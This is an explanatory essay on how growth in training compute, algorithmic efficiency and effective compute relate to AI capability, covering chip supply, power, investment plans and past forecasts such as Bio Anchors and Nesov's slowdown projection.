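# Compute growth and the pace of AI progress: why slower compute growth need not mean slower capability gains

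## Compute, effective compute and capability

Developers train each generation of AI models with far more computing power than the last, and each generation can do more. Many forecasts of AI progress are based on that link, but chips, electricity and money all limit how fast computing power can grow. If that growth slows, AI progress need not slow in step, because training methods also improve and a given increase in computing power may not always bring the same gain in ability.

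### What goes into a training run

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats over trillions of pieces of text. Many developers then add rounds in which the model attempts problems and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

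Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. It grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a developer with a larger budget can spend it on a bigger network, more data or both. The largest runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), which are factors of ten.

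More training compute should help because a bigger network can capture more of the patterns in its data, and more data gives it more patterns to capture. A stronger reason to believe it helps is that larger training runs have consistently produced better models, according to *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Methods also changed over those years, so this record alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their training methods but differ in size. The models with more training compute could handle longer tasks, and the relation was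 close to a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales, though it flattened somewhat at the top.

Laboratories use chips to train models, to test research ideas (experiment compute) and to run finished models (inference compute). The distinction between these uses matters once AI systems start doing research themselves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models automated research with inference compute alone, and warns that the model therefore leaves out any bottleneck in training or experiments. Below, C stands for training compute only.

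### What better algorithms add

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in quality. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. The difference comes from better methods and data, and improvement in these is called algorithmic progress.

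Researchers quantify algorithmic progress by how much compute newer methods save. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed falls to a third, A triples. One simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

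It helps to picture a graph with training compute along the bottom, on a logarithmic scale, and capability up the side. For a fixed set of methods the models lie on a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left: the same capability now takes less compute. But the developer can also keep the compute where it was and read upwards to the new line, where the same budget yields a better model. To get that better model with the old methods, the developer would have needed a larger run. The size of that imaginary run is the effective compute:

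**E = A × C**

where A equals 1 for the methods of some reference year. Tom Davidson's 2023 study of AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, illustrates the idea by supposing that one FLOP spent with the software of 2025 might be worth ten spent with the software of 2020.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which was about four years older. Better pretraining algorithms account for a factor of perhaps 5 to 50, so raw compute contributed most of the increase over this period. Those proportions could change, and much of the argument about a compute slowdown depends on whether they do.

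E = A × C also implies that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor whether the training run is small or large. Cunningham and colleagues adopt this assumption as a working simplification but point to evidence against it.

### Growth rates and capability

Because A and C multiply, their logarithms add, so log E = log A + log C. Their growth rates also add when measured in OOMs per year. Growth of 5× a year is 0.70 OOMs, since 10^0.70 is about 5, and growth of 3× is 0.48. Together they make 15×, or 1.18 OOMs. Davidson's framework further splits C into dollars spent on a run and FLOP per dollar, so it adds three growth rates instead of two.

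*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 10× a year as a conservative estimate of growth in effective compute, and Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses about 15×.

Capability is what a model can do, as measured by tests or useful work, regardless of what it took to train. The definition excludes training inputs because forecasters often talk about effective compute as though it were capability, and if the two were the same, it would make no sense to ask whether one might slow without the other.

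Two measures of capability recur in the literature. One, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines scores from many tests into one number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability from the scores. It assumes, admittedly falsely, that a single number can capture what a model can do. Only differences on the scale are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

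The other measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. It therefore measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks.

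When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A steady rise in ECI points therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so comparing the two requires measuring the time horizon's growth in doublings per year.

Suppose now that capability depends on effective compute and on nothing else. Whitfill and colleagues write this as Y = F(AC), where Y is the time horizon and F can be any smooth function. Over a short period, the gain in capability is then the slope of the curve multiplied by the distance moved along it. In words:

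**growth of capability = (capability gained per OOM) × (growth of C + growth of A, in OOMs per year)**

The slope applies at the current scale and may change as models grow. As a rough guide, Cunningham and colleagues use a figure from earlier Epoch AI work of 6.5 ECI points per 2.7-fold increase in compute, or about 15 points per OOM. At 1.18 OOMs a year, the identity gives 17 or 18 points a year. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. One of the inputs is therefore probably too high for the recent period, though a gap of this size is not alarming with such rough estimates.

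### Two claims about a slowdown

A slowdown in C can fail to reach capability in two quite different ways.

One claim is that growth in physical compute, the raw count of operations, can slow without slowing growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For this to hold, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency must rise by as many orders of magnitude per year as the growth rate of physical compute falls. The claim therefore depends on whether laboratories can find algorithmic savings faster while their training runs are growing more slowly.

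The other claim is that capability can keep improving at the same rate even if effective compute grows more slowly. When A and C together fall short of their old pace, either each OOM of effective compute has to bring more capability than before, or capability has to come from something that E leaves out. The obvious candidate is inference compute, since a model that spends longer on a question can often give a better answer with no further training.

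Evidence that algorithmic efficiency (A) is rising may not be evidence that extra effective compute (E) is becoming more useful. A laboratory that matches last year's best model with a tenth of the compute has raised A, but it has not yet shown that the next order of magnitude of E will add more capability than the last. The link between E and capability can also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which algorithmic efficiency accelerates but capability does not, because models are approaching a ceiling and each efficiency gain improves them less.

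In both claims, "slower" refers to a growth rate. Suppose a developer's largest run is 10^26 FLOP. After three years, its largest run would be about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP if compute grew 5× a year, and about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP if it grew 2.5× a year. The second path is a severe slowdown, but its final run is still about sixteen times the size of the starting run. If the level of compute fell instead, next year's largest run would be smaller than this year's. Even then, effective compute might not fall. If A tripled every year, C could shrink by two thirds annually and E would stay constant.

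### A worked example

If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, both close to recent estimates, effective compute grows 15× a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. If compute growth then drops to 2.5× a year while efficiency growth stays at 3×, effective compute grows 7.5× a year, or 0.88 orders of magnitude.

When the annual growth factor of effective compute halves from 15× to 7.5×, growth slows by 26% on the logarithmic scale the identity uses. Growth in compute alone has slowed by 43%, from 0.70 to 0.40 OOMs a year, but the total slows less because algorithms still contribute 0.48 OOMs a year.

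| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Capability per OOM | Capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× (1.18 OOMs) | 1.00 | 100% |
| Compute slows, nothing else changes | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× (0.88 OOMs) | 1.00 | 74% |
| Algorithms speed up to compensate | 2.5× | 6× | 15× (1.18 OOMs) | 1.00 | 100% |
| Each OOM brings more | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× (0.88 OOMs) | 1.34 | 100% |

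*Growth is per year; the last two columns are relative to the first case.*

The last two rows show what each claim requires. To keep effective compute on its old path, algorithms must improve 6× a year instead of 3×. That is 0.78 OOMs a year instead of 0.48, or 63% faster. If effective compute grows at the slower rate, each OOM must bring 34% more capability to keep capability on its old path. Capability would also stay on its old path if algorithms improved 4× a year and each OOM brought 18% more capability.

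Unless something offsets it, slower compute growth delays progress. A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes about 2.6 years at the original pace and 3.4 at the slower one. Such delays affect takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research or the economy to far exceeding humans. Davidson estimates the length of takeoff in the same way, dividing a distance in effective compute by a speed. The length of takeoff is separate from its start date, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reserves "timelines" for the wait before takeoff.

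The 26% figure holds only if nothing else changes, and the actual loss could be larger or smaller. Laboratories need chips for experiments as well as for training, so whatever slows C may slow A too. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, and they conclude that the time horizon's growth rate falls in proportion to that of compute, which would mean a loss of 43% in the example. However, AI systems that take over more of the research might raise A even as C slows, and the capability gained per OOM may not stay constant. Later sections examine how plausible it is that nothing else changes.

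## How fast computing power is growing and what would slow it

The example above slowed compute growth from 5× a year to 2.5×. The compute used in training runs is still growing at the faster rate, but the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only temporarily, if a few laboratories take a larger share of the world's chips or a laboratory uses more of its own chips for a single run.

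If every chip worked equally hard, the compute of a laboratory's largest run would be:

**world chip capacity × the laboratory's share of it × the run's share of the laboratory's chips × the length of the run**

As with effective compute, the growth rates of the factors add up. But a share cannot exceed 100%, and a company with competitors cannot let one training run go on for years, so eventually only the world's chip capacity can keep growing.

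### Current growth rates

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, and the world's stock had tripled within the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. Sales growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds the signs of this statistically insignificant and suspects a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

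OpenAI's total compute has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years. Anthropic had about 1.19 million (range 0.84 to 1.72 million) at the end of 2025. OpenAI's growth rate is more certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI has published its electrical capacity for each year. The best evidence for 2026 is spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at 4× a year and OpenAI's at 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

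The 5× trend for the largest runs is based on little data after early 2025, because the leading developers no longer publish much. The largest run with a known estimate, the one for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

Compute used for research and for serving users is harder to track. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That is a 1.8× increase in dollars, or perhaps 2.7× in computing power if OpenAI's costs fell as fast as chip prices. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than the year before, so compute for serving must have grown faster than the total. Newer chips are also especially well suited to serving because they have more memory and faster links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's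 capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6×.

| Quantity | Recent growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter, worldwide | 2.5× since 2024 | 0.40 |
| Stock of AI chips, worldwide | about 3× in 2025 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× in 2024 and 2025 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's research and training | perhaps 2.7× in 2025 | 0.43 |
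| OpenAI's serving of users | more than 4× in 2025 | over 0.60 |
| Largest training runs | 5× since 2020 | 0.70 |

### How reallocation hides a slowdown

Suppose a laboratory's total compute grows 2.5× a year, and its largest run starts with 10% of the total. To keep that run growing 5× a year, the laboratory doubles the run's share each year until it reaches 40%.

| Year | Total compute | Run's share | Largest run | Everything else |
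|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 250 | 20% | 50 (5×) | 200 (2.2×) |
| 2 | 625 | 40% | 250 (5×) | 375 (1.9×) |
| 3 | 1,563 | 40% | 625 (2.5×) | 938 (2.5×) |

*Arbitrary units; growth since the previous year in brackets.*

For two years, the largest run shows no slowdown because experiments and serving absorb it. In year 3 the run's growth rate halves, although the laboratory's total compute keeps growing at the same rate. Raising the run's share to 80% would keep it growing at 5× for one more year, but would shrink everything else, including service to the customers who pay for the chips, from 375 units to 313. Because the run starts with 10% of the total, reallocation can never multiply it by more than ten.

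Real laboratories have this kind of room. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, training-data generation and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

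OpenAI has not always used that room. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even as the research budget grew. A smaller training run for a flagship model is therefore weak evidence that a lab is short of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the world does only until they hold most of the world's AI chips. Together they had perhaps 15–20% of the working chips at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, they start from 20% and grow 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3×. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5× a year, they reach 80% in about three years. After that, the two companies could keep growing 4× a year only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

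### Cost, lead times and power

The cost of training the largest models has risen 3.5× a year, and each dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together these multiply to 5.2× a year, which accounts for all the growth in training compute. At these rates, training compute grows tenfold every 17 months, and each tenfold increase costs about six times as much as the one before. A developer that starts with a $1 billion run would need $6 billion for the next tenfold increase, then $36 billion, then $216 billion, in a little over four years. If spending stopped growing, compute would still grow by 49% a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.70.

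Larger projects also take longer to build. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long a project takes to go from planning to use at each scale of investment.

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
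| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A cloud company can supply a thousand chips within days, enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. A developer that needs tens of thousands has to buy them, and delivery takes months. Meta waited six months for 10,000. Hundreds of thousands of chips require a new building, and a million or more require over a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large power plant. Beyond that, existing factories can't make enough chips. Upgrading a factory requires specialised machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive. They then have to be installed and tuned, and the tuning takes months. Building a new factory takes around three years, and permits can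 add more time.

Edelman and Ho's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Longer lead times slow growth because investors prefer to fund one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next, so each delay pushes back every later expansion. If OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion in 2025, kept growing 2.2× a year, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With lengthening lead times, it would get there around 2035. Edelman and Ho also expected laboratories to keep training runs growing 5× a year for another one or two years by reallocating compute to them.

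So far, developments have been more favorable than this forecast. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, triple that of 2025, so its growth has sped up. Some projects are also expected sooner. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The longest lead times in the table are for new factories, and those are still to come.

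Power may limit growth sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year. At that pace, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030. OpenAI's plans imply slower growth than it has had recently. Its capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and it forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5× a year. The company's target for 2030 is 30 gigawatts, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*, which implies growth of only about 1.4× a year after 2027. Chips will do more per watt by then, so compute might grow around 1.8× a year, less than half its recent pace even on a logarithmic scale. Companies revise such targets, however, and in recent years they have usually raised them.

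In 2025, chip production was also limited by shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (which joins memory and processor in one unit), not by the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Supply was still tight in spring 2026, when chip rental prices were about 30% higher than at the start of the year.

### Investors and the spending plans of late 2026

The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had not cut back by the end of October 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies' combined spending plans for the year came to $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The top of that range had fallen by $5 billion since July because Microsoft's suppliers were late with capacity that it still wanted.

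Shareholders were less comfortable, and the four companies lost $900 billion of market value in one day after publishing these results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon were spending more cash than they took in, and Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to raise $85 billion by selling new shares. A lower share price makes raising money this way more expensive. Even so, Alphabet told analysts that its spending would pass $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion, according to 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*. Bank of America expects the big cloud companies together to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

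Spending by the cloud giants has risen about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5, which matches the growth rate of quarterly chip sales. Bank of America's forecast is about 1.6 times the four companies' plans for 2026, though it may cover more companies. On that basis, chip sales would grow around 2.4× in 2027, barely slower than now. The plans therefore do not yet reflect the autumn fall in share prices. Because data centers take two years to build, the fall might not affect the number of installed chips before 2028.

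Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that AI laboratories can raise enough money for compute for now. The Anthropic deals it describes count against the idea that investors wait for results. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a project that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, partly because suppliers shared the risk. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The main part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unguaranteed debt pays 8.5%. The lenders also release the chip money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so they still show some of the caution that Edelman and Ho described, but in much smaller steps.

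The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck, and puts the total bill by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. The disagreement is partly about dates, since a market that can lend $50 billion to one laboratory's suppliers may still be unable to lend trillions. Which view proves right will probably depend on revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, to an annual rate of over $40 billion. But a boom in computing spending has ended before. Epoch AI notes that US spending on computing reached about 1% of GDP by 2000, then fell as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper.

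Companies can also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it put off its next large training run by at least six weeks. Such a delay leaves the chips available for experiments or customers. It would slow the growth of a company's total compute only if it lasted long enough to change what the company orders.

### Predictions of a lasting slowdown

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that the growth of training compute would soon slow and might already have begun to. Training cost too much, chips were scarce, and very large models needed so many processors working together that data traffic between them became congested. CSET expected better hardware and algorithms to make up for only part of the slowdown.

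The predicted slowdown did not happen. In CSET's own example, a 2020 model used 600,000 times the compute of a 2012 model, which is growth of 5.3× a year, and growth since then has been almost as fast. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, investors funded spending that had looked unaffordable, and engineers learned to run systems of more than 100,000 chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how chip factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. A forecast of slower growth is better supported today than it was in 2022, because that switch can happen only once and spending on AI infrastructure is now approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

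The most detailed such forecast, Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing speed rises about 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55× a year. Part of this comes from falling prices, which let a dollar buy about 1.4× as much computing each year, but most comes from higher spending. If the trend continued, a single training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought just about possible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stopped growing, computing speed would grow only 1.4× a year, which is almost four times slower on a logarithmic scale. The computing speed of training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase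 would take until about 2050.

Training text runs short at about the same time. A model with an efficient current design, trained on the 2028 system, would ideally use about 1,400 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can reuse text several times, but each repetition helps less, so Nesov expected later increases in compute to bring smaller gains than earlier ones.

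Readers who replied to Nesov mostly agreed that growth would slow but disagreed about how much. One estimated growth from chip supply instead of money, multiplying growth in chip efficiency (1.35×), chip production (1.65×) and the largest run's share of all chips (1.5×), and got about the same rate as Nesov for the next few years. After that, the share stops growing but factories still expand a little, so the commenter expected 1.56× a year, a slowdown of 2.8 times. Nesov arrived at a similar figure after allowing for AI companies slowly getting richer, which brought the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Others pointed out that competition could erode Nvidia's large profit margins. Nesov replied that this would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years and would probably happen before 2030, making the later slowdown look even sharper. Another objection was that growth could slow even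 more, because if chip sales stop growing, so does the money for designing better chips, which puts even the 1.4× in doubt.

Nesov's spending limit now looks too low. Amazon alone planned $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, so one company could fund a $140 billion system, though a $770 billion system would still exceed what all four giants together planned to spend that year. The hardware is on trend for 2026. The largest known data center has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 1.1 million Nesov projected. Nesov's projection for 2028 is around 15 million, four times what Epoch AI expects at Hyperion that January. Laboratories may close some of the gap by training across several sites.

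If compute growth slowed sharply, AI progress might not slow noticeably for years. One commenter expected that the effect of a large slowdown by 2029 would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems, and a fixed stock of chips can support useful experiments for a while before good ideas become harder to find.

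## How algorithmic progress is measured, and what effective compute leaves out

If chips and money do become harder to get, the growth of effective compute will depend more on algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can't count algorithmic efficiency the way they count chips, so they infer it by comparing models. Their estimates of how fast it improves for language models range from about 3× to 60× a year. The rate affects how much a compute slowdown would matter. In the earlier example, where algorithms improve 3× a year, the slowdown reduced the growth in effective compute by 26%. The reduction would be 18% if algorithms improved 10× a year, and 32% if they improved 1.7× a year, the rate in an early study of image recognition.

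### Comparing old and new methods

The basic way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance, find how much training compute an old method and a new one each need to reach it, and divide the old figure by the new. The result, called the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new one.

Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020, as the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. They rebuilt six leading networks from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, and recorded the FLOP this took. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Over seven years, that is an improvement of about 1.7× a year, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

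Few people can afford to retrain large language models for such a test, so researchers usually compare models that have already been released. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. If that pace held, the saving would be about 40× a year. The two models were about equally good before the final stage of training, so the saving did not come from that stage. But the newer model scores higher partly because it writes out long chains of reasoning, which make it more expensive to run than the older, larger model.

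### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their statistical model also assumed, falsely, that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date. Anthropic, for instance, thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption of equal methods could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might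 be as much as nine times slower.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper of 2025, which supplied the method behind the ECI, deals with part of this problem. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

where k is how much capability extra compute brings and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for the most capable models over time and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, ln(training compute) would have to grow by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. Algorithmic progress was therefore about 6× a year.

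That number is fragile because it depends on k, which comes from only twelve models. With Llama 2 alone, k is 0.20 and progress is 4× a year. With Llama 3.1 alone, k is 0.12 and progress is 20× a year. A lower k raises the estimate because compute then accounts for less of the past improvement, leaving more to algorithms, and because each unit of capability converts into more compute.

The capability added by better algorithms varies much less, from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year, while the frontier as a whole advanced by 0.55. These figures imply that if training compute had stopped growing and algorithms had kept improving at the same pace, capability would still have grown at about half to three-quarters of its actual rate. This result is more useful than the multiplier for judging a compute slowdown, although statistical noise widens the range for algorithms' contribution to between 0.1 and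 0.5 units a year.

| What the estimate covers | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Language models, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Time horizon of language models | 3× | 2–40× |
| Most capable language models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Language models with the best methods for their time | 9× | 3–40× |
| Catching up with earlier language models, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2–200× |

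*The ranges come from different methods and are only roughly comparable.*

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. Older estimates miss the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024. The best ECI score has also grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The choice of test also affects the estimates, because laboratories can train towards well-known tests, which makes their methods look more efficient than they are in ordinary use.

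Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed these estimates and put progress at about 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

At 10× a year, methods would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. The two networks do not look different enough to explain that much improvement, and the most likely explanation is better data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages with little filtering, whereas developers now select text carefully, pay specialist companies for more, and have strong models write some of it. Figures for training compute usually leave out the compute those strong models used, so some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from compute used elsewhere. That part of the progress would slow if compute growth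 slowed.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress describe how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls. Researchers choose a score on a benchmark index and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. For models released between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a median of 16× a year across score levels. An average weighted toward the levels with the most data is almost 60× a year.

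Estimates of algorithmic progress at individual capability levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. xAI had made up for less efficient methods with a very large training run, so the estimate started from too much compute and overstated the rate of progress. A similar pair, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out about a month apart with a fivefold difference in compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be 5^12, or over 200 million times a year.

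Followers also have help that leaders lack. They know that the capability level is achievable, and often roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation can only bring a small model closer to the level of an existing teacher. A laboratory whose best model took 10^25 FLOP to train cannot use distillation to get a much better model from another 10^25 FLOP.

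ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

Progress at the frontier is the rate that belongs in E = A × C for a leading laboratory, but it is harder to measure than catch-up progress. It depends on how well the methods of, say, 2020 would have worked with the budgets of 2026, and nobody has run that experiment. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate to larger budgets. Catch-up rates probably overstate frontier progress, but they could understate it if old methods gain very little from extra compute at large scale, because matching a new frontier model with those methods would then take an enormous training run.

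### The error in the Cotra and Davidson forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast, known as Bio Anchors, of when AI would match humans. She estimated how much effective compute such an AI might need, based partly on the computing power of the human brain, and how soon developers would reach that amount. Her median date was around 2050. Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

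In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had come close on how fast spending would rise and how fast computing would get cheaper. They had made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a large one by assuming that algorithms would improve about 1.3× a year, when Epoch AI's figure was 3×.

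Over ten years, algorithmic progress of 1.3× a year compounds to a factor of 14, and progress of 3× a year to a factor of 59,000. Crox's figure for compute growth, which draws partly on projections for later years, is 3.6× a year. Combined with algorithmic progress of 1.3×, effective compute grows 4.7× a year, and with 3× it grows almost 11×. Suppose human-level AI needed twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers had in 2020. With the same growth in physical compute, developers would reach that level in about 18 years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and in under 12 at the faster rate.

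Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, and said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. She adjusted their rate of 1.7× a year downwards because she expected progress towards a broadly capable AI to be slower than progress in image recognition, a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers were trying to raise. The rate should have been adjusted upwards, though her argument was reasonable, because even 1.7× a year was too low. Astral Codex Ten suggests that matching AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while many remained to be found on harder tasks.

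The 3× that Crox used as the correct answer is one of the lower estimates in the table above, so a forecaster who adopts it today could repeat Cotra's mistake on a smaller scale.

### Where a single multiplier fails

Some better methods make the line of capability against compute steeper. E = A × C leaves this out because it assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, which would shift the line without changing its slope.

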